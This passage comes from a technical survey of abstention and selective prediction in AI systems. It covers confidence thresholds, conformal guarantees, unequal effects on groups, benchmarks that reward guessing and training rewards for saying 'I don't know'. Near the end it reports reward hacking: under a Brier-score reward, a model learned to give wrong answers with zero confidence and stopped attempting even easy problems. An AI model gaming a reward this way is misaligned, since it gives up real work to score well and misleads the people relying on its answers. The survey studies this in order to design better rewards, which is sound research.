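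The self-check helped less on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. The same model's error at 80% coverage fell from 0.444 to 0.395, while a perfect ranking would have lowered it to about 0.339. With an error limit of 10%, the model could still answer almost nothing. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, AUROC fell from 0.562 to 0.363. An AUROC below 0.5 means that right answers usually scored lower than wrong ones, so abstaining on low scores would tend to remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Phalod suggests that a self-check may detect weak reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood, though the two tests differ in too many ways to establish this.

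A simpler method, summing the log-probabilities of an option's tokens instead of averaging them, was often as good as the self-check and needs no second question. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B had an error rate at 80% coverage of 0.235 on ARC-Challenge and 0.375 on TruthfulQA. Summing can also change which answers the model chooses. It must have produced more right answers on ARC-Challenge, because its error rate there is lower than any ranking of the original answers could achieve. At 50% coverage on ARC-Challenge, however, the self-check had the lower error rate, 0.121 against 0.148. These models are small by 2026 standards, and multiple-choice questions are much easier to score than free text, so the results may not carry over to the systems most people use.

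A model can also abstain about as often as it should but on the wrong questions. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide before answering whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. They counted a mathematics problem as within a model's ability if at least one of five attempts succeeded. One version of Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% that were within its ability, but only 79.0% of its decisions were correct. Attempting every problem would have been correct 81.8% of the time. A different training method raised the share of correct decisions to 87.8%.

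### Is a system that stays in its own domain safer?

Instead of scoring each case, developers can build a system for one subject and have it refuse everything else. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this makes a system safer. They calculate expected harm as

expected harm = Σ P(d) · ε(d) · H(d)

where P(d) is the share of questions in domain d, ε(d) is the system's error rate there and H(d) is the harm from a mistake. If the system makes almost no errors in its own domain and refuses all other questions, the sum is close to zero.

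The arithmetic is correct, but the formula leaves out the value of right answers. By this measure, a system that never answers is the safest, because its expected harm is zero. In the five-band example, never answering would also minimise harm, but it would score 0 instead of 432.

Including the value of right answers leads back to Chow's rule. If a right answer in domain d is worth V(d), refusing the whole domain is better than answering all its questions only when

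ε(d) · H(d) > (1 − ε(d)) · V(d)

Suppose a general model errs on 20% of the questions in a domain, where a right answer gains one point and a mistake loses one. Refusing these questions gives up an average of 0.6 points each. If a mistake loses nine points instead, refusing them avoids an average loss of one point each. Even then, the model might do better by answering only the questions on which it is confident. A fixed boundary makes most sense when mistakes carry a large penalty and the model's confidence scores outside the boundary can't be trusted.

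Leitão Filho and colleagues illustrate their argument with Mini-Enedina, a model with 37.5 million parameters that calculates how power-transmission shafts bend and wear. They trained it on 60,000 computer-generated problems. On 6,000 more from the same source, all its outputs had a valid structure and passed an automatic numerical check. Outside its domain, the model produced repetitive, incoherent text instead of refusing. A person would notice this at once, but a program using the output might not. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare Mini-Enedina with a general model trained on the same problems, or ask engineers to assess its work. The experiment therefore doesn't show that narrowness itself made the model more reliable.

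### Unequal effects on groups

If confidence scores matched the true chance of being right for every kind of case, Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.75 would ensure that each answer had at least a 75% chance of being right, whichever group of people it concerned. But scores that are accurate on average can still be badly wrong for a particular group.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this problem in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In each, a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube. These may well be the patients who have not yet been diagnosed or treated.

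As coverage fell, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Results for the group with the lowest initial accuracy varied:

- On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs, this group's accuracy fell.
- On three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some levels of coverage and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as average coverage fell to half. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them widened from 12 to 20 points.

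The explanation uses the margin, which equals the confidence score if an answer is right and the negative of that score if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero. Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. About 69% of its answers are right, and withholding every answer with confidence below 1 raises this to 82%. If the mean is −0.5 instead, only 31% are right, and the same threshold lowers this to 18% because most of the confident answers are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad class of symmetric distributions, including the bell curve, raising the threshold steadily improves a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily worsens it if it starts below.

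A group above 50% can still fall behind. On all five datasets, the worst group did worse under real abstention than under a calculated benchmark that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them without regard to group.

One remedy is to make the model similarly accurate for all groups before adding abstention. Researchers did this with a training method called group DRO, which concentrates on whichever group the model currently handles worst. Abstention then improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset they tested. Group DRO requires labels for each training example's group, which developers do not always have.

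Later evidence casts doubt on how widely the remedy works. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a model to detect toxic comments. After ordinary training, abstaining on 30% of comments cut the overall error from 5.35% to 0.75%. The error for comments mentioning white people was 20 percentage points higher than for comments mentioning no identity group before abstention, and still 11 points higher afterward. For comments mentioning women or men, the difference almost disappeared. After group DRO, abstention raised the overall error because the model's confidence was only weakly related to whether it was correct. Jones and colleagues found that group DRO helped on comments from the same source, so its success may depend on details of the training. Some of Surana's groups were also small, with 276 test comments mentioning white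 people.

A system can also refuse to answer some groups more often than others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), which studied predictions about students' work, found abstention rates of 19–22% for every gender category, but 15–18% for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones. Such a difference is not necessarily unfair, since under Chow's rule a system refuses more often where cases are harder. The consequences depend on whether a refused person gets prompt attention from an expert or no service at all.

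The choice of confidence score can change which inputs a system declines to answer. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) used three image models to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with a target of answering 80% of pictures. One score was the difference between the model's ratings for its top two answers. This difference is large when the bird and the background suggest the same answer, so the system more often declined pictures of birds in unusual surroundings. The share answered in the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share. Using only the top rating reduced this gap to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the overall error rate on the pictures answered by about 2 points.

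The second score did less well on NICO++, a larger collection of pictures of everyday objects in different settings, where it raised the error in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one of the models, it was no better than mixing random noise into the first score, which also evens out refusals but makes them less useful. A developer therefore has to measure both coverage and selective error for each group on the actual task. These measurements could also help expose deliberate misuse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would prefer not to serve.

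## Can a limit on the error rate be guaranteed in advance?

A developer may pick a confidence threshold at which 10% of the answers released in testing are wrong, then find that 13% are wrong in use because the system happened to do better on the test cases. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, accounts for this chance variation. The developer first chooses an acceptable error rate, then uses a modest number of labelled cases to calculate a threshold that keeps errors within that rate on average. The method works even if the system's confidence scores are inaccurate, but it assumes that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones.

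### Conformal prediction with 100 cases

Suppose a system identifies birds in photographs by giving each of 200 species a probability. The developer has a calibration set of 100 photographs that were not used in training and whose species an expert has identified. The system may output several species for one photograph, and the developer wants the output to leave out the correct species at most 10% of the time.

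1. For each of the 100 photographs, the developer calculates a score, which is one minus the probability that the system gave to the right species. A high score means that the system thought the right species unlikely.
2. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the target error rate. Here 101 × 0.9 is 90.9, so it is the 91st. Suppose this score is 0.96.
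3. For a new photograph, the system outputs every species with a score of 0.96 or less, which means every species with a probability of at least 0.04.

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 100, the score of its right species is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions in the combined ranking, leaving ties aside. The system's output includes the right species whenever that score falls in the first 91 positions, so the chance of including it is 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th score instead of the 91st would give only 89.1%, which is why the formula uses n + 1. The condition that makes all positions equally likely is called exchangeability.

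Publications on conformal prediction call the 90% "coverage". Here coverage keeps its other meaning, the share of cases in which a system answers.

The 90.1% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new photographs. With one particular set of 100, the true figure is typically about 3 percentage points higher or lower. Very low error targets also need larger calibration sets. A 1% target needs at least 99 calibration photographs, and with 100 the threshold is the highest score in the set, so one photograph that the system misjudged badly determines the threshold for every later one.

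To meet the guarantee, the system lists more species when it is less certain. If it gives goldfinch a probability of 97%, it lists only that species. If a blurred photograph leaves 18 species with 5% each, it lists all 18, which helps the user very little. A weak model can therefore have the same guarantee as a strong one, but with much longer lists.

Language models make this problem worse because a question has no fixed list of possible answers. Mohri and Hashimoto explain in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) that nobody can score every possible text and that the resulting sets of answers are too large to use. Researchers have therefore applied calibration to other decisions, such as whether to answer, which claims to keep and how precise to be.

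### Setting an abstention threshold

A user who gets a single answer wants a limit on selective error, the share of given answers that are wrong. Conformal prediction limits how often a set of answers leaves out the right one, and conformal risk control extends this to other kinds of error. But Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) point out in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* that the original version of conformal risk control requires the error to move in only one direction as the threshold changes. Selective error can move either way, because a stricter threshold may remove five right answers and no wrong ones, which raises the share of wrong answers among the rest.

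Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use confidence bounds to choose a threshold for releasing answers. For each possible threshold, they count the wrong answers it would release on the calibration set and calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. They then choose the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping this upper bound below the target. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure reports that the target is unattainable.

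Suppose the target error rate is 10% and the developer accepts a 5% risk of setting too loose a threshold. If a threshold releases 100 calibration answers, the developer can accept it only if at most 4 of them are wrong. The limit is 4 because a system with a true error rate of 10% would make 4 or fewer mistakes in 100 answers only 2.4% of the time, but 5 or fewer 5.8% of the time. With 1,000 released answers, the limit is about 84 mistakes, so more data lets the developer work closer to the target. With fewer than 29 released answers, the developer can't accept the threshold even if every answer is correct.

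Dong and Shinnou tested seven older open models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, using half for calibration and half for testing and repeating the split 100 times. They estimated uncertainty by sampling ten answers per question and measuring how much their meanings differed. These are the results for four of the models, using the exact bound in the example above, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound:

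| Model | Error when it always answers | Error, 10% target | Coverage, 10% target | Error, 5% target | Coverage, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 9.2% | 86.5% | 4.4% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 9.2% | 76.6% | 4.3% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 9.0% | 60.8% | 4.1% | 39.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Halving the permitted error reduced coverage by another 20 points for the three better models. For Vicuna-13B, no threshold met the 5% target in 86 of the 100 splits, and in the other 14 the error averaged 5.5%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the guarantee, under which an "unattainable" result counts as a success. When a target is nearly unattainable, the few thresholds that pass may do so because the calibration set happened to be favorable.

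The proof is also stricter than the experiments. It requires the developer to list the thresholds beforehand. Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the proof divides the permitted 5% risk equally among them. The experiments take the thresholds from the calibration data and allow each one the full 5%. Dong and Shinnou justify this with a method that tests thresholds in a fixed order, but that method normally stops at the first failure, and their algorithm continues. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the experiments, though the error rates they achieved are reassuring evidence about these datasets.

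### Deleting doubtful claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so withholding all of it loses the true ones. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to write an answer, split it into separate claims and score each claim by how many of five further answers to the same question also contained it. Deleting every claim that scores below a cut-off leaves a shorter answer.

The calibration works much as it does for birds. Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and only the third is false. The cut-off has to be above 3 to delete the false claim, which also deletes the true claim that scored 2. Mohri and Hashimoto find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim from each calibration answer, sort these cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 100 answers and a target error rate α of 20%, they take the 81st.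 An answer counts as an error if even one false claim remains, which is a demanding standard for a biography with a dozen claims.

For short biographies, only about 25% of GPT-4's original answers were free of false claims. Deleting claims to meet a 20% error target raised this to about 80% but removed roughly half the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, the share of error-free answers rose by about 15 points, and a quarter of the claims were deleted. The gain was similar on mathematics problems, where about 10% of the claims were deleted. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled only 50 answers per dataset, by hand, because they had found many mistakes in crowd workers' labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the average result was very close to the target, but the standard deviation across splits was about 9 points.

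The text left after deletion can be true but incomplete. One answer listed four people called John Estes, and after deletion it described only the blues guitarist. In a problem that asked for the sum of three powers of i (the square root of −1), GPT-4 got one power wrong, which made the total wrong. Deleting the false claims left correct steps but no solution. Deletion suits a biography better than a calculation because the reader of a calculation needs the final answer.

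### Giving a less precise answer

A system that is unsure whether something happened in 1957 or 1958 can say "in the 1950s". Jiang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4o write a series of increasingly vague statements, each covering more of the sampled answers. They used a calibration set to decide how many samples a statement had to cover to meet a given error limit. They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, with error limits from 55% to 95%. Even the strictest limit therefore allowed more than half of the statements to be wrong. Accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower limit, so the statements were not much vaguer than the guarantee required.

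A claim that is guaranteed to be true can still be uninformative. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to rewrite claims to match a requested level of confidence. At the lowest level, the model left Miguel Díaz's full date of birth unchanged. At the next level, it gave only the year, and at the level above that, it stated that his birthdate is not a common one.

To compare vagueness with deletion, researchers need a measure of how much information remains. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

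information = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) / log(number of things of that type)

The online database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the information that would be lost by deleting the claim.

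Goren and colleagues had five models rate their confidence in each claim and in several vaguer versions of it. They then kept the most specific version that passed a confidence threshold. Compared with deleting claims that fell below the threshold, this reduced the average error across levels of retained information (the area under the risk–coverage curve) by 20.7% for biographies and 13.2% for questions on 38 subjects. They also used 30% of the prompts to set the threshold for a chosen error rate, and the error rate on the remaining prompts was close to that target.

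The gain over deletion can be small when the original answers are already good. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied several methods to the same GPT-5.4 answers to 2,280 questions. They limited unsupported claims to 10% and, among the thresholds that met this limit, chose those that best balanced detail against error.

| Method | Unsupported claims among those released | Detail kept |
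|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.7% | 100% |
| Withhold whole answers | 1.8% | 62.9% |
| Delete claims | 1.2% | 92.5% |
| Use a vaguer version or delete | 1.4% | 93.8% |

Withholding whole answers was clearly the most wasteful method. The difference between the last two rows is slight and depends on counting a vaguer claim as 60% of a precise one. Judging by the figures, the method reworded only about 260 of the 11,705 claims. The original answers already met the 10% limit, so this experiment is useful for comparing editing methods but is a weak test of whether calibration can enforce a limit.

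### The average can hide a bad group

Suppose 90% of a system's released answers concern easy questions and 10% concern hard ones, and that 5% of the easy answers and 55% of the hard ones are wrong. The overall error rate is 10%, so the system can continue this way indefinitely and still meet a 10% guarantee. A separate guarantee for every question would need many calibration cases similar to that question, which developers rarely have. A guarantee for each of a few groups of questions is more realistic.

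In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a confidence-bound threshold for each group and for the broader groups that contain it. They divide the permitted 5% risk among all the groups because every group must meet the limit at once. The system first tries the threshold for the question's narrowest group. If the answer doesn't meet that threshold, or the group has too few calibration cases to set one, the system tries the broader group. The broader group's threshold is based only on calibration questions that the narrower groups left unanswered, because those are the questions it must handle.

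The researchers tested this on 1,172 school science questions, half of them for calibration, with a 10% error target. The dataset had no difficulty labels, so they sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard by the model's confidence. Replacing a single threshold with group thresholds lowered Qwen3-4B's coverage from 84.9% to 47.8% and its average error from 7.0% to 1.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, coverage fell from 69.5% to 47.5% and average error from 6.7% to 2.0%. The overall error exceeded 10% in about one run in ten with a single threshold and in none of the 500 runs with group thresholds.

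Most of this protection came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues tightened the single threshold until it answered as many questions as the group method, it protected the worst group about equally well. With Qwen3-4B, that group's error rate exceeded the limit in 1% of runs under either method. But they had to run the group method first to know how far to tighten the single threshold. The group method's practical advantage is that it finds a safe level automatically, with a formal guarantee for each group. The version they tested has a slightly weaker guarantee than the strictest one they prove, which requires separate calibration data for each level of groups.

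The benefit did not extend to MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, which both got more than 56% of the questions wrong, abstained on every question. Llama-3.1-8B answered some questions, but its error rate in its worst group exceeded the limit by 1.4 percentage points.

### When new cases differ from the calibration set

Exchangeability fails when users begin to ask different questions. Salem and colleagues calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and tested it on a mixture in which half were hard. Qwen3-4B's error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of runs. Because they had used the model's own confidence to define difficulty, they repeated the test using another model's confidence, and the error rate still exceeded the limit in 31% of runs. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced this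 to 2% of runs or less, because the questions within each level had changed much less than the mixture.

Groups help only with changes the developer anticipated when defining them. A new instruction to reason before answering changed how Qwen3-4B's confidence related to its accuracy. With the old threshold, 20.3% of its released answers were wrong, twice the limit. Recalibrating on answers to the new instruction cut the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

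The calibration labels can also differ from what users would call an error. Dong and Shinnou counted a free-text answer as right if an automatic measure of its similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6, so their limit applies only to errors as that measure defines them. Random labelling mistakes mainly reduce coverage. When Salem and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels, Qwen3-4B's coverage with a single threshold fell from 84.9% to 56.6% and its error fell too, because most of the reversed labels marked right answers as wrong. A judge that regularly accepts fluent but false answers would instead make the threshold too loose.

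Recalibration after a change needs newly labelled cases. Salem and colleagues started with no labelled science questions and measured how many Llama-3.1-8B needed to answer science questions under a 10% error limit. With 25 labelled questions, the model could not answer any under the limit. With 50 it answered 27.7%, and with 500 it answered 70.4%.

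## What happens when language models are taught to say "I don't know"?

A threshold withholds an answer after the model has written it, but a language model can also abstain by writing "I don't know" instead of answering. Developers can train a model to do this, but most of the tests they compete on give no credit for it.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, so even an unlikely guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In terms of Chow's rule, the penalty for a mistake and the threshold for answering are both 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine grade this way, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which ask hard academic questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10,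 but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

Pretraining already makes a model guess at rare facts, and these tests give developers little reason to stop the guessing later. Developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a change that makes a model more cautious can seem to make it worse. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the first three.

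| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Coverage | Selective error | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 76% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 48% | 54% | −4 |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy than the newer model but makes almost three times as many mistakes. The newer model is clearly better for anyone who might act on a wrong answer. But it should have abstained even more often, since over half of the answers it gave were wrong. If a wrong answer lost as many points as a right answer gained, both models would have scored higher by answering nothing.

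### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target t. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The formula comes from solving Chow's threshold for the penalty. For a target of 0.75, it gives a penalty of 3, but the first version of the paper lists 2, which would make answering worthwhile above a confidence of two-thirds.

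The American SAT used to penalize wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams have done so too. The unusual step here is telling the model about the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often scores better when the penalty is high, and one that rarely abstains scores better when it is low, so developers would have to agree on a single value for every purpose. If the penalty is stated, one model can do best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains.

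In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) used the correct penalty of 3 and tested the proposal on four models from 2025. They first asked all 4,326 SimpleQA questions without mentioning any penalty. They then added a simple check in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The published scores include accuracy and the share right minus the share wrong, and the other figures can be calculated from these to within about a point.

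| Model | Right | Wrong | Selective error | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Selective error, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 47% | 42% | 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 49% | 36% | 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 45% | 34% | 20% | 37% |

For GPT-5, the check avoided about 30 mistakes and lost 7 right answers per hundred questions. Few users would object to that trade, but it would have lowered GPT-5's score on an accuracy leaderboard by seven points.

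The researchers then stated the scoring in the question, offering partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for mistakes, which creates the same incentive. With scoring equivalent to a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the check raised the scores further, to 0.30 and 0.26. When Claude Opus 4.5 was instructed always to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so about a quarter of the answers it had been withholding would probably have been right.

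However, the models did not adjust enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues also report that the check improves scores when mistakes carry no penalty, but for that condition they changed it so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The improvement came from that choice, since abstaining cannot raise plain accuracy. They also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. In everyday use, a model that abstains well only when told the penalty would still have to work out how serious a mistake would be.

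### Where models stood in late 2026

Some public tests now penalise mistakes. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. An automated system wrote its original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without web access, and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. If the right figure is 24.8, an answer of "25" is partly right.

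The test reports three main measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is 100 times the share right minus the share wrong. It ranges from −100 to 100 and corresponds to a penalty of 1.
- The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not fully right, including partly right answers and abstentions.

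The third measure, the hallucination rate, is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It is easy to confuse with selective error, but its denominator leaves out the right answers. In the original version of the test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, which Jackson and colleagues describe as low. But the model answered about 22% of all questions wrongly (26% of the 84% it didn't get right), which is more than it answered correctly. Its selective error was about 58%, if partly right answers count as withheld.

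The same conversion works for newer models. The share of all questions answered wrongly equals accuracy minus the net score, which is also the hallucination rate times one minus accuracy. Partly right answers again count as withheld. The figures below without an asterisk come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), and those with an asterisk are calculated from them.

| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Coverage | Selective error |
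|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 46 | 69%* | 22%* | 90%* | 24%* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59%* | 54 | 11% | 5%* | 63%* | 7%* |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48%* | at most 46* | 4% | 2–4%* | at most 50%* | at least 4%* |

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the test, and Google's Carbon has the highest net score. Per hundred questions, Fable gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. With a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

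Argon, another Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate. It is not among the three leaders, so the limits in its row assume only that its net score is no higher than Fable's. On that assumption, it must leave at least half the questions without a fully right or wrong answer. We can't tell how reliable its answers are from its hallucination rate alone. If its accuracy were only 20%, a hallucination rate of 4% would mean that about one in seven of its answers was wrong.

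These results don't show which of the three models is best at recognising its own mistakes, because each answers a different number of questions. To match Carbon, Fable would have to withhold about 27 more answers per hundred questions, including 17 wrong ones. A stricter threshold might achieve this, but the test measures each model only at the rate it actually answered.

Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge a flaw in the net score. A model that never answered would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Scores from that test are not comparable with the v1.1 scores above, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for models.

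### Rewarding "I don't know" during training

The most direct way to teach abstention is to reward it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes the responses that earn higher rewards more likely. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for "I don't know". Under this rule, answering earns more on average than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models on about 8,000 examples and tested them on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with four possible answers plus "I don't know".

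| Reward r | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / withheld | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45% / 49% / 7% | 65% / 27% / 7% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

With r at −0.5, choosing randomly among four options scores as well on average as abstaining, and both models stopped abstaining altogether. At 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, probably because it was right only 47% of the time when it had to answer everything, which scores −0.06 per question on average. Abstaining guarantees 0.3, so a model with that accuracy that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones scores much better by never answering. Qwen was right 67.5% of the time, which scores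 0.35, slightly more than always abstaining would. Training could therefore raise Qwen's score above what it would get by always answering or always abstaining if it learned to withhold only some answers.

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce mistakes without a severe loss of accuracy, but their results for Qwen are less encouraging. At r = 0, Qwen made as many mistakes as before training, and its share of right answers fell by 10 points. At r = 0.3, mistakes and right answers each fell by 17 points. Selective error did fall from 29% to 18%, so the trade is worthwhile if a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good. With only about 100 test questions, differences of several points could easily be due to chance.

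Rewards can also fail to teach abstention. On free-form mathematics problems, Granite wrote "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that the model sometimes produces, and after training with r at −0.25, Granite never abstained. The researchers then showed Granite examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the right answers with "I don't know", before applying the rewards with r at −0.5. After this training, Granite abstained on 39% of the problems, answered 35% correctly and answered 26% incorrectly.

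That is about half as many mistakes as before training. But the version that never abstained got 66% right, so its selective error was 34%, compared with 43% for the version that had learned to abstain. In this case, learning to solve more problems made the answers the model gave more reliable than learning to abstain did.

### When a reward for honest confidence backfires

A model can answer and state its confidence as a number, instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know". Each user can then disregard answers below a chosen confidence threshold. Developers can reward accurate confidence with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If a model states a confidence c, the reward is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets the highest average reward by stating 0.7.

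This reward has a loophole, because a model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models learn to exploit it. They trained Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters under several rewards and measured how many questions it answered correctly on two datasets. HotpotQA-Modified contains questions about supplied texts, some of which the researchers had removed, and DeepMath-103K contains mathematics problems.

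| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath-103K, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 for a right answer, plus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| 1 for a right answer, plus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

The last two rows differ only in the weight of the Brier score. If a model has a chance p of being right and states it honestly, its average reward with weight k is

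p − k · p(1 − p)

With k = 1, the expected reward is p², which is positive for any p above 0 and rises with p, so the model gains by trying to be right. With k = 2, it is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right would then average −0.12 for an honest attempt, but 0 for a wrong answer given with a confidence of 0. Qwen's accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, where honest attempts have the lowest expected reward. Late in training, it sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 instead of attempting an answer.

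Giving up below a 50% chance of being right can be reasonable, since Chow's rule recommends it when the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer. But on DeepMath-103K, the model almost entirely stopped giving right answers, even on the easy problems, more than half of which it could solve after ordinary training. On another set of math problems, the same reward did almost no damage. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when models exploit such rewards, and they tested only small models, with at most 4 billion parameters.

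They also identify rewards that close the loophole. The model must earn the most on average by stating its confidence honestly, and that average must rise with its chance of being right. One way to meet both conditions builds on the stated penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose that a model faces the same question at every confidence target t, and that by stating a confidence c it agrees to answer at every target below c. At each of those targets, it earns 1 for a right answer and loses t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. The weighted sum of these scores is always a safe reward, whatever weight the developer gives each target. Weighting each target by 2(1 − t) produces exactly the reward in the third row of the table.

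### Does abstention need its own training?

Developers could also train a model only to answer well, then have it abstain whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. A fair comparison of the two approaches has to hold coverage, the share of questions answered, constant. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

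They therefore took models trained to abstain, measured how many questions each answered, and set the threshold on the alternatives to answer the same number. They compared three training methods:

- R-Tuning shows the model examples in which "I don't know" replaces the answer wherever the model originally failed.
- TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and usually 0 for abstaining.
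- UCPO also uses reinforcement learning, but varies the rewards during training to keep the model from abstaining too much.

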